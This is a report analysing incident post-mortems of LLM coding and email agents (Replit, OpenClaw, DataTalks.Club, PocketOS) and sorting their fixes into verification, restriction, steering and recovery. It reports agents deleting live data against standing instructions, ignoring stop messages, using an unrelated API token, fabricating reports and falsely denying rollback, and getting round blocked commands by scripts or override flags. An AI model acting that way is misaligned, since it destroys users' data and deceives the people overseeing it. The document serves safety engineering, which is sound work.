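# Post-mortems of LLM agent failures: where the errors arise and whether the fixes add verification

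## How an agent's output becomes an action, and what counts as checking it

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses actions that other software carries out. The actions may be shell commands, file edits, database queries or emails. Programmers use agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code to write and run software, while general assistants such as the open-source OpenClaw manage inboxes and calendars. Sometimes an agent does damage, for example by wiping a live database or reporting work it never did. The people who ran or investigated the system may then write a post-mortem, an account of the failure, its causes and the repairs. With such accounts, it is hard to determine where the error arose between the model's text and the harm, and whether the repair checks anything or prevents the harm in some other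 way.

A language model only produces text. The code around it, which engineers call the harness, builds the prompt, reads the model's output, runs its actions and returns the results. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, defines the harness as infrastructure that "mediates between model output and external action", and distinguishes it from the environment, the files, databases and websites that the agent acts on.

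### One pass through the loop

Suppose a server is running out of disk space, and an engineer asks an agent to delete the application logs older than 90 days. (The episode is invented, but the commands behave as described.)

The harness first assembles a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI's Bolin (2026), lists what the prompt contains in Codex: general instructions, a description of each available tool, guidance on when to ask the user for permission, the current folder, and finally the user's request. The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request in a set format for the harness to run a named function with given arguments. Here the function is `shell` and the command is `find /srv/app/logs -type f -mtime +90 -delete`, which deletes files in the log folder that have not been modified in over 90 days.

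Before any file changes, the harness has to parse the model's output, that is, work out which function the model has requested and with what arguments. It then checks whether the call is permitted. According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, the operator can approve a tool in advance, block it, or have the harness ask a person each time. The operator can also attach a hook, which is code that runs before the tool does and can reject the call. A rejected call doesn't end the run. The model receives the rejection as though it were the tool's result, and typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed. Permission systems differ a good deal between products. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, counts three layers of permission in Claude Code (hooks, a model that rates the risk, and a dialog with the user) and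 four in Codex, the last of which is a sandbox, an operating-system barrier around what the command can touch. Claude Code has a sandbox too, but the user must switch it on.

If the call passes, the computer executes it with the permissions of a particular account. The harness adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. A long task can repeat this dozens of times, so small error rates compound. Liu calculates that an agent that gets 99% of its steps right, with independent errors, completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

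The loop stops when the model produces a message with no tool call, such as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for". Nothing in the basic loop checks whether that file exists. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, describes a loop common to Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw that has six phases, none of which tests whether the work was done. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) does list a verifier among a harness's parts, a component that checks whether the agent accomplished the task instead of relying on the model's report. A model may also check its own work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude edits some code, re-runs the failing tests and only then reports success. But unless the operator has added a check, the loop would also have ended if Claude had reported success without re-running the tests.

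### Five places where the deletion can fail

The model's decision may be wrong even when its command carries out that decision correctly. For example, the engineer asked for application logs, but the model also picks the nearby security audit logs because they take up more space. The cause of a bad decision can also be earlier in the conversation. When a conversation grows too long, harnesses replace its older part with a summary, and according to Anthropic's documentation, specific instructions from early on may not survive this. If the engineer had said at the start "leave the audit logs alone", the harness may have dropped that instruction before the model chose the logs.

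An agent can also make the right decision but translate it into the wrong call. `find` evaluates its command line in order, and GNU, the free-software project that maintains a widely used version, warns in its manual that putting `-delete` first makes the program try to delete everything below the starting folder. If the model writes `find /srv/app/logs -delete -type f -mtime +90`, the command deletes the new logs along with the old. The harness can introduce errors too. It might offer a deletion tool that takes a list of files from the model and pipes it through `xargs`, a standard utility that turns lists into commands. As GNU's *Deleting Files* explains, `xargs` splits its input at white space by default. A file called `/srv/app/logs/march backup.log` becomes two names, and the second, `backup.log`, refers to a file in whatever folder the agent is working in.

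A third possibility is that the command runs with more authority than the task needs. GNU's worked example includes an attack on a common way of deleting old files, in which `find` passes file names to the program `rm`. An attacker who can rename a folder inside the search area swaps it, at the right moment, for a link to the system's configuration folder. If the command runs as root, the account with unlimited rights, it then deletes the file that lists the machine's users, which an ordinary account could not do. It is also easy to misjudge which limits apply to an agent. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own guardrails. So an agent that deletes the logs through a cloud provider's tool acts outside the sandbox, with whatever access that tool has.

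A sensible request, translated well and run with modest privileges, can still go wrong because of the state of the environment. For example, `/srv/app/logs` on this server might be a shared disk where the accounts department keeps its only copy of last year's invoices. Those files are old and in the right folder, and the agent has permission to delete them.

Finally, the result that comes back may mislead. According to the Linux manual page *unlink(2)*, if a process still has a file open when its last name is removed, the file remains in existence until the last such process closes it. If the application is still writing to an old log, `find` can therefore remove the log's name without freeing any disk space. The agent's message that it has freed the space is then false, although every step reported success. Failures can also be lost on the way back. `find` signals a failed removal with an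 error message and a nonzero exit status, and a harness that passes on only the command's normal output would lose both. The same place also covers a final message that claims a deletion when the model never issued the call, although the model is the source of that error.

Real failures often involve several of these at once. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows the idea of a chain of causes from accident research and sorts the links into system factors (training, the standing prompt, the harness), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the available information) and cognitive errors in what the agent observes, understands, decides and does. Because this sorts by kind of cause, it groups a faulty parser with faulty training data and separates an over-privileged tool from the harness that let the agent use it. Sorting by position along the route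 is more useful for finding where a check could have stopped the action.

### Two boundaries, two percentages

People who discuss failures "at the boundary" between model and software can mean a narrow boundary or a wide one. The narrow boundary is the step where the harness reads the model's output and turns it into a call. The wide boundary is everything between that output and its lasting effect: reading, permission, execution and the result sent back.

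In two of ten imaginary reports about the log agent, the model decided to delete the wrong thing, and in a third it put `-delete` in the wrong position. In a fourth, the harness split a file name. Of the other six, two involve excessive rights, two a folder with unexpected contents, and two a misleading success result from the operating system. Only the split file name lies at the narrow boundary, so the share is 10%. Seven of the ten lie within the wide boundary, which makes the share 70%. Both figures are accurate, but readers who missed the definition would draw opposite conclusions from them about whether to blame the model or the software around it.

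The shares of different fixes also depend on which boundary is used. A confirmation dialog shown to the engineer before a deletion counts as a fix only under the wide boundary. Results also depend on which failures a study includes. Research on "agent-reactive" bugs, which appear only when the harness mishandles a particular model response, excludes from its counts the failures that any response would have caused.

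### Kinds of fix

In this report, verification means a check that can stop or flag an action. Four of the eight kinds of fix add such a check. The other four may work as well or better, but they don't add one.

| Kind of fix | What it does | For the log agent |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: format check | Tests whether the call names a real tool and has usable arguments | The harness rejects a call with no command in it |
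| Verification: precondition check | Tests the call against a rule or a fact about the world before it runs | A script lists the matching files and stops if any is an invoice |
| Verification: approval | Makes the action wait for a person or a second program to agree | The engineer reads the command and confirms it |
| Verification: outcome check | Compares the effect with the request afterwards | A script measures free disk space before the agent may report success |
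| Restriction | Removes the ability to act | The agent's account can delete nothing outside one folder |
| Steering | Tries to change what the model outputs, by prompt or training | The prompt tells the model never to touch audit logs |
| Recovery | Makes damage reversible | Files stay in a holding area for 30 days |
| Monitoring | Records or displays activity without testing it | The harness keeps a history of commands |

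Checks differ in what they can catch. A format check passes the misplaced `-delete` because the command is well-formed. GNU advises running the command with `-print` before adding `-delete`, which would catch the error. With `-print in the same wrong position, the command would list every file in the folder, and the engineer would see the mistake before deleting anything. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists permission checks, policy rules, argument validation and human gates that a harness may apply before a tool runs. All of these are verification as the term is used here, but because they run before the command, none would detect that the disk is still full afterwards.

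Approval is the easiest check for companies to add, but there is reason to doubt how effective it is. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who received too many security warnings stopped paying attention to them. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, and describes a mode in which the user approves a whole plan at the start. This reduces the number of prompts, but the user is no longer checking individual commands. An engineer can approve a sound plan, such as "Delete logs older than 90 days", without checking where `-delete` appears in the command. Having a second model approve actions avoids the fatigue, but Doshi and colleagues object that such models catch some problems and provide no guarantees. They propose that software outside the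 agent intercept every call and use fixed rules to block it, require it, allow it or refer it to the user. Their evidence so far is a formal model of a calendar agent, in which the rules eliminated the leaks of private data that an automated search had found without them. They had not yet built the interceptor for a working agent.

A prompt that tells the model to ask before deleting anything is steering rather than approval, because the command still runs if the model doesn't ask. A gate in the harness that holds the command until somebody answers is approval. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) makes much the same distinction when it calls an instruction in a project file a preference and a permission rule a control, and adds that organisations which write their standards into such a file have only documented an intention. Post-mortems can blur this distinction, since "the agent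 now asks for confirmation" could describe either.

Some repairs are hard to classify. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one in LangChain, a popular library for building agents. The harness required a YES or a NO, a model answered "Not relevant (NO)", and the developers loosened the parser to accept the answer. This repair is clearly at the narrow boundary, but it removes a check, because the harness now accepts text that it used to reject. It was probably the right thing to do, but it counts as none of the eight kinds.

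Giving an agent a separate database restricts what it can damage without checking its output. A company whose agent has wiped live data may give it a copy to work on, with no access to the original. If the agent issues the same destructive command again, the command runs unchecked to completion, but the customers' data is safe. I would not rank restriction below verification, because it still works when nobody is paying attention. The two can be hard to distinguish. A rule that inspects each command and refuses some of them is a precondition check, and therefore verification, whereas removing the agent's shell access is a restriction. Monitoring also starts to become verification when somebody compares the command history with a stated condition and can raise an alarm.

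None of the works above uses this scheme. The coding is new and based on judgement. Each case below ends with a sentence or two applying the scheme.

### Who writes the records

How much anyone can code from an account of a failure depends on who wrote it and what that person could see. Company post-mortems come from the engineers who ran the system. They can have the complete logs, prompts and change history, but Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find. A victim's report comes from the user who lost something. That user knows what they asked for and which accounts they connected, but usually cannot see what the harness did with the model's output. Journalists rely largely on statements from those two parties and may have no logs.

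Issue trackers, the public lists of bug reports that accompany open-source projects, are less polished but better in one respect, because anyone can read the code changed by an adopted fix and see whether it contains a check. Chen and colleagues describe users, bystanders and developers arguing in these trackers over symptoms, attempts to reproduce them and possible fixes. Incident catalogues are further removed from the event. Their editors work from news articles and voluntary submissions, so their coverage depends on what journalists and submitters chose to report.

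Even when a failure is well known, public information can leave out most of the steps that led to it. In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give away confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public advisories that the harness had failed to filter the email and the reply, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for the user's request or had recognised that it wasn't and complied anyway. They write that investigators would need the activity logs and the model's reasoning traces to find out, and the record of what Microsoft changed to judge the fix.

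## Replit and OpenClaw: agents that acted against a standing instruction

In two of the most widely reported agent failures, the agent changed something its user had told it to leave alone. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent wiped a live database during a code freeze its user had declared. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted mail from an inbox that its owner had asked it only to review.

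### The Replit deletion

Replit runs a website where people build and publish apps by describing them to an agent, a practice called vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app there that held records of executives and companies. In a post of 18 July 2025, which Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces, he wrote that he had returned to the tool the day before "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". By the end of that day the agent had deleted the production database behind his live app.

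A code freeze is a period in which nobody may change the software. A company with its own engineers can enforce one by locking the code and withdrawing the right to publish, but Lemkin could only type his into the chat. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) quotes his standing rule to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". His company's own account, SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, counts eleven warnings in capital letters. It also explains that a development session could reach live data because Replit apps then used a single database for testing and for customers, where Lemkin had assumed there were two.

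According to SaaStr, the agent saw some database queries come back empty and then ran "destructive commands" on the live data. The commands erased 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The account doesn't list the commands, so it is unclear whether the agent made a bad decision to delete the data outright. It may have made a reasonable decision but carried it out with the wrong command, such as an update to the table structure that wiped the rows as a side effect.

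By Lemkin's account, the agent then fabricated reports and user data, denied that Replit had a rollback function, and told him that it had "destroyed all database versions". Replit did have a rollback function. *Replit App History*, by Neon, the company that then hosted Replit's databases, describes a feature that returns both code and data to an earlier state. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, a rather unsympathetic account, points out that Replit's quick-start guide already covered rollback, including database changes, and that Lemkin seems to have believed the agent over the guide. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually.

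Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's confession. The agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. I would give the confession very little weight as evidence of the cause; the command log would be much better. A model that has to explain an earlier action produces a plausible explanation from the conversation in its context, and this one was also making false statements about backups.

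Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted production data while working in development. In the post, which NDTV reproduces, he wrote that this "should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem. Replit does not appear to have published the post-mortem, so its account consists of Masad's posts, its changelog and its documentation.

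### What Replit changed

Masad's announcement and SaaStr's list of the changes contain five technical repairs.

| Announced in July 2025 | What users got | Kind of fix |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases | In beta within days; the agent can no longer write to the production database | Restriction |
| Staging environments | Later, an optional temporary copy of the live app for trying out changes | Verification (precondition check), if the user runs it |
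| One-click restore | Code by default, the development database on request, live data by a separate procedure | Recovery |
| Agent access to Replit's documentation | 1 August 2025 | Steering |
| A planning or chat-only mode | 5 September 2025, since replaced by requests in plain language | Restriction and approval, later steering |

Separating the development and live databases is the fix that would have saved Lemkin's records. Masad wrote that it would prevent such deletions "categorically", and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported the beta that same month. According to Replit's current documentation, *Development and production*, the agent can work freely on the development database but can only read live data, through a copy.

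The agent can still affect live data in one way. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies the structural changes from the development database to the production one, so if the agent has dropped a column in development, publishing drops it in production too. Replit therefore flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them. This safeguard, which was not on Masad's July list, combines a precondition check with approval. It depends on the user understanding what Replit is asking. If the agent has renamed a table and the user fails to confirm that it was a rename, the data in that table is lost.

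Some apps went on sharing databases for almost a year, until Replit shut down the shared databases on 8 June 2026. Copying an app on Replit's older system also copied its database address, so both apps and their published versions used the same data. Meanwhile, some users wanted the old arrangement back. In a thread on Replit's forum, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user calls the separation "a little annoying" during active development, and another suggests pointing the live app at the development database, which would remove the protection that the separation provides.

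The one-click restore Masad described was largely backups that Replit already had. Users also need to take care when restoring because, according to Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, a rollback restores the database only if the user ticks a box, and the box covers only the development database.

Replit's *August 1, 2025* (2025) announces access to the documentation, which addresses the false claim about rollback by giving the model better information. But nothing forces the model to look anything up before it answers, and no software checks the answer against the state of the backups. SaaStr's article goes further and calls for companies to verify what an agent reports about recovery independently of the agent. None of the five repairs does this.

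Masad promised a planning mode "so you can strategize without risking your codebase", as quoted in Tessl's *From vibe coding to vibe planning*. Tom's Hardware interpreted his announcement more broadly, to mean that a code freeze would now "actually stick". Replit released the mode in September (Replit, 2025). According to Replit's *Plan Mode*, the agent could discuss and list tasks but could not modify code or data until the user gave approval by pressing "Start building".

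Plan mode did not always work. According to Replit's changelog entry *April 3, 2026* (2026), the software had until then "silently ignored" users who switched the mode on after their first message. A user in another forum thread, *Plan vs Build in the new Replit UI*, complains that the agent was making changes in Plan mode, though others there had trouble seeing which mode was on. Replit has since retired the switch. Its current page, *Plan mode*, tells users to ask for a plan in ordinary language and to "say explicitly when you want a plan without changes". This is steering, and Lemkin had been doing roughly the same thing.

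The Replit incident fits three categories in this report's scheme: the agent decided to break the user's rule, had more authority than the task needed, and gave false reports afterwards. The main fix restricts the agent. Replit also added verification, but it applies at publication rather than to the agent's individual commands.

### Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had let an OpenClaw agent tidy a small test inbox, and it had behaved well for weeks. She then connected it to her real inbox. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reproduces her posts. She had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to".

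Yue's screenshot, which Willison describes, shows the agent running shell commands against Gmail. One includes the comment "Nuclear option" and a plan to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Yue asked what it was doing at 6:00 pm, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

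TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports the loss of more than 200 emails. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in an international AI incident monitor, reports that "hundreds" were deleted. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The commands referred to trashing, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so the loss may not have been permanent.

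Yue said her real inbox was so large that it "triggered compaction", during which the agent lost her original instruction. This explanation is plausible, but she has not published the session log, and Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* presents it as her belief.

### How compaction drops a rule

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an agent reading through a large inbox fills it quickly. The harness then makes room through compaction, the summarising step mentioned earlier. OpenClaw's documentation from around the time of the incident (OpenClaw, 2026) describes a version of compaction that keeps recent messages intact. An instruction from the start of the session is among the oldest text, so it survives only if the summary repeats it.

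Summaries tend to preserve the task and its progress because the agent needs them to continue, but it can continue without a prohibition. In records of real programming sessions, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what not to touch about six times as often as descriptions of what to build (*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*). They also gave frontier models a long programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Task scores mostly held up because the agents could re-read their own files to recover what the summary omitted. Likewise, Yue's agent could always fetch her inbox again, but the order to wait existed only in the conversation.

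Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, modelled an experiment on Yue's case. They asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to suggest deletions from an inbox and not to act until told. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the harness compacted it, meaning it replaced it with a summary. A scripted user message such as "continue" followed. No message authorised a deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. In one of those 30, the summary restated the task as deleting promotional mail and spam, and the agent deleted ten messages.

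The summary had kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was lost (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it survived (8%). This fits Yue's explanation well, though the agent still left the mail alone in most sessions without the rule.

How often rules disappear depends heavily on the setting. In their wider tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of user constraints on average, but they mostly used small open-weight models and placed each constraint among about 100,000 tokens of other material. GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model, kept from 7% to 98%. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) tested Claude Code's own compaction prompt on 20 real agent configurations and found that 53% of safety rules survived one round and 10% survived five. I wouldn't use any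 of these figures as an estimate for a particular product. But all three studies found substantial losses, and the two that followed repeated compaction found that the losses accumulate.

This also explains why Yue's weeks of testing misled her. If the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, as she thought, her tests never exercised the step that failed. Users may not know when compaction happens. Replit's agent used to show an "Optimized Agent memory" message and block work for half a minute or more, until Replit (2026) moved the process into the background. The change is more convenient but removes a cue for users to repeat their instructions. Codex has also had a compaction bug, discussed below with the issue trackers.

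### What OpenClaw changed

The next release came within about two days. According to the notes for the test version (OpenClaw, 2026), the harness would now abort when a user typed "stop openclaw" or one of several similar phrases, with or without exclamation marks and in several languages. It would also abort on the exact phrase "do not do that". The final version included the same change (OpenClaw, 2026). The notes don't mention Yue, but she had typed two of the phrases. Her other message, "Stop don't do anything", might still fail to stop the agent, because the harness requires the stop phrase to stand alone.

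This repair is useful but hard to classify. The model no longer decides whether to stop, but the harness tests nothing by itself. The user has to be watching, notice the problem and type the right words, and by then the first messages are gone. I would count it as none of the eight kinds, though it makes human monitoring more effective.

A later OpenClaw change, *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable*, deals with compaction more directly. It lets users choose which parts of AGENTS.md, a file where they keep standing instructions, the harness puts back into the conversation after each compaction. By default it restores "Session Startup" and "Red Lines", so a rule in "Red Lines" would come back every time. Yue gave her instruction in the chat, so this change would not have preserved it unless she had also copied it into the file.

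Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that would cover instructions given in the chat. A separate program extracts the user's constraints from the conversation and appends them to the summary, which raised retention above 90% in their three controlled scenarios. But retaining a rule does not ensure that the agent follows it. When they repeated the inbox experiment and restated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent deleted mail without permission in 13 of 100 sessions, less than half the earlier rate but still far too high for practical use. The summaries were unchanged, so a misleading task description in them may have competed with the restated rule.

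The OpenClaw failure began in the harness before the model produced its output, so its origin is outside both the narrow and the wide boundary. The wide boundary is still relevant because the harness then executed the deletions without asking anyone. Restoring a rule after compaction is steering, and neither of the project's changes verifies a deletion.

### Did the model disobey?

In its entry, the OECD blames the agent for "ignoring a critical safety rule". This explanation is fairly convincing for Replit. Lemkin had repeated his rule so often that at least one copy was probably in the context, and the agent could cite the rule when he confronted it. Compaction can't be ruled out in such long sessions, and the agent may have been able to cite the rule only because Lemkin had just repeated it. But he had been complaining for days that the agent ignored freezes.

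It fits OpenClaw less well. If the summary left out Yue's instruction, the model could not have disobeyed it, because it was no longer in the prompt. Her stop messages are harder to explain, since they were recent and compaction would have kept them. Perhaps the model received "Do not do that" and carried on, or perhaps the harness held her messages back while the commands were running. The session log could show which happened, but the screenshot is not enough to tell.

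The alternative explanation, that the system let the agent act, applies to these two cases as it does to every case in which an agent does damage. It therefore explains little unless we also ask whether the task required the permission that allowed the harm. Yue's task did not, because an agent can suggest deletions with read-only access, which Gmail supports. Lemkin's agent did need to change a database to build the app, but it did not need to change the live one or to make changes during a freeze.

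This seems to me the better way to judge the two cases, because the answer doesn't depend on why the model broke its instruction. A separate database would have protected Lemkin's records whether the model had ignored the rule, misunderstood it or lost it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a reconstruction of the incident, in which current models wiped the live rows in about half of the sessions, but in none where the tests used a temporary database.

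Restricting the agents would not have given either user everything they wanted. Yue presumably meant to approve some deletions eventually, so she would have needed an agent that could delete and a harness that held each deletion until she approved it. Lemkin wanted a freeze on the whole app, which his company's article calls "simply impossible within Replit's architecture". Separating the databases does not provide one, because the agent can still rewrite the app's code while the user believes a freeze is in force.

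## DataTalks.Club and PocketOS: valid commands sent to the wrong target

Replit now gives its agent a disposable copy to work on, but this protects live data only as long as the agent's commands go to that copy. In two incidents in early 2026, agents' commands deleted live systems instead. On 26 February, Claude Code destroyed the course platform of DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data and machine learning, while removing duplicate cloud resources for Alexey Grigorev, who runs it. On 24 April, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, while doing a routine job in the company's test environment. Both commands were well formed, so a format check would not have caught them.

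### What a state file does

Grigorev's platform ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS), and he managed it with Terraform, which can create or destroy entire setups, as Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* explains. The user writes a description of what should exist, such as a database, a network and some servers. Terraform keeps a record, the state file, of which AWS resource corresponds to each item. The command `terraform plan` lists the differences between the description and the record, and `terraform apply` makes the changes. If the state file is missing, Terraform has no record of the existing resources, so it plans to build the whole setup again even when the original is still running.

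`terraform destroy` deletes every resource recorded in the state file Terraform is using. The command doesn't name a server or database, so depending on the state file, it can remove resources created by mistake or take a live service offline. Terraform normally lists what it will delete and waits for the user to type "yes", but the `-auto-approve` flag skips this confirmation.

### How the old state file came into use

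Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, published a post-mortem in his newsletter, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and later gave Rootly an interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He had wanted to host a second website on AWS. Claude Code advised a separate Terraform setup, but he added the site to his existing project, which saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

He had also just changed computers. He thought his state file was in online storage, but it was on the old machine. When Claude Code ran Terraform on the new one, the plan was to create about a hundred resources, but Grigorev had expected five or six. He was still taking this in when the agent began to apply the plan, because he was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission requests. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates.

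Grigorev asked the agent to find the duplicates through AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. In the Rootly interview he adds that he told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. Meanwhile he fetched an archive of the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the new resources with the old ones. The agent unpacked the archive into its working folder. The production state file replaced the new one, and Grigorev didn't notice.

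The agent then reported that it could not finish the job resource by resource and would run `terraform destroy` instead, calling this "cleaner and simpler". That would have been reasonable if the earlier state file had been in place. Grigorev thought it logical and let the command run. The command removed the course platform's network, servers and load balancers, along with a database that held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards.

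A person did see this command before it took effect. According to the post-mortem, Grigorev "didn't stop the agent", while in the interview he recalls thinking "Let's nuke it", which sounds more like active consent. Either way, he knew which command the agent would run but not what it would delete. He might have learned this from Terraform's list of resources to be deleted, but his timeline describes the command as "auto-approve", so Terraform would not have waited for him to read the list.

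Grigorev was calm at first, because AWS backed up the database every night at 2 am. But the deletion request had covered the automatic backups too. The event log still showed that night's backup, but nothing opened when he clicked on it. He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill, and an engineer replied within 40 minutes. AWS had kept a snapshot that customers cannot see. Exactly 24 hours after the deletion, AWS restored it to his account, and he rebuilt the database from it, with 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers alone. He was lucky, because nothing he had set up could have recovered the data and he hadn't known that AWS kept such copies.

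### What Grigorev changed

He made most of his repairs while he waited for AWS.

| Safeguard | Kind of fix |
|---|---|
| The agent may no longer run commands or write files; Grigorev reads each plan and runs it himself | Restriction and approval |
| Deletion protection on the database, in both Terraform and AWS | Verification (precondition check) |
| Backups that Terraform does not manage, with further copies in S3, Amazon's file storage, which keeps old versions | Recovery |
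| A nightly trial restore of the latest backup | Recovery |
| State file moved to S3 | None of the eight |
| A separate Terraform project for the new website | Restriction |

Deletion protection is the easiest of these fixes that would have saved the database. AWS won't delete a protected database until somebody turns the protection off, whatever the state file contains. Terraform might still have destroyed some of the servers, but it can rebuild those from the description fairly quickly, as Grigorev found that night. Terraform's own protection setting is stricter because it makes Terraform reject any plan that would destroy the database.

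He concedes that anyone with command-line access can switch the protection off, and an agent has that access if its user does. In the interview he retells a story from Twitter about a Codex agent that could not run `rm -rf`, which deletes whole folders, and wrote a Python script to do the same thing. Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* describes a similar problem with the company's database tool. When one of the tool's warnings halts a command, the error message names the flag that overrides the warning, and agents use it. Deletion protection would probably have been enough for Grigorev's agent, which was trying to delete duplicates and would have met an error about a database it had no instructions to remove. It is less reliable against an agent that looks for a way around the refusal to finish its task.

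Moving the state file to S3 is harder to judge. Terraform will now find the right record when run from a new laptop, so it won't create duplicates again. But the move doesn't make `terraform destroy` safer, because anyone who runs the command in that project now has the production state file from the start. The other safeguards have to protect production from that command.

The trial restore is the most elaborate repair. Each night at about 3 am, a script builds a new database from the latest backup, runs a simple query to check that the data is readable, and then stops the copy, which remains available as a spare. Grigorev admitted that he had never tested a restore from end to end, and the script addresses that. Although it is a check, it tests the backup rather than the agent's actions, so this report counts it as recovery.

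Grigorev may have relaxed some of these safeguards since. In the post-mortem he was considering separate AWS accounts for development and production, but by the time of the interview he had kept a single account to avoid the extra work for one person. He also told Rootly that an agent should have no access to a production database, but that he accepts the trade-off in his own case. He didn't mention the ban on agents running commands, so it is unclear whether it still holds.

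In this report's scheme, the failure falls inside the wide boundary. The harness translated the call correctly, but the decision relied on a wrong assumption about the environment's state, partly because the agent had changed that state. The agent also had the authority to delete production. Grigorev's repairs include verification, but most restrict the agent or make its damage reversible.

### PocketOS and the token

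The PocketOS deletion has two first-hand accounts, from parties with opposing interests. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours after the deletion, when he still thought three months of data were gone. Railway, which hosted the database, replied within days with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by its head of solutions, Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

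They agree on the sequence. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a database. In a file unrelated to its task, it found the API token it needed, a password that lets a program give instructions to Railway. It then sent Railway a single request containing the instruction `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier, and the deletion took nine seconds.

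The primary accounts, by Crane and Abdelwahab, both reproduce the command, which went to Railway's own address with a Railway token and deleted everything in one request. Later retellings disagree about the token. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) calls it a "root API token", a loose version of Crane's complaint that every Railway token is "effectively root". Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, wrongly describes it as an AWS key and has the agent delete the database and then go looking for the backups. The AWS error matters for the remedy, because Smith's article relays a security vendor's claim that its product would have flagged the AWS key or stopped the request before it reached AWS.

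Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains. He says he had no warning that it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab confirms that the token had "account scoped access", the widest Railway offers, which covers every project in every workspace the user belongs to.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have had a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's users have been asking for limited tokens for years without getting them. Abdelwahab replies that tokens for a single workspace or project already existed, and that a project token can cover just one environment, though he admits that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious. Both can be right, because they mean different limits. Crane wanted tokens limited by type of action, while the tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited by workspace, project or environment. The only exception on his list is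 OAuth, a system for third-party apps that act on a user's behalf. A token for managing production domains would have needed access to production, and on Abdelwahab's description it could presumably still have deleted the production volume. A token for the test environment alone would have prevented the deletion, but it wouldn't have worked for the job Crane had in mind.

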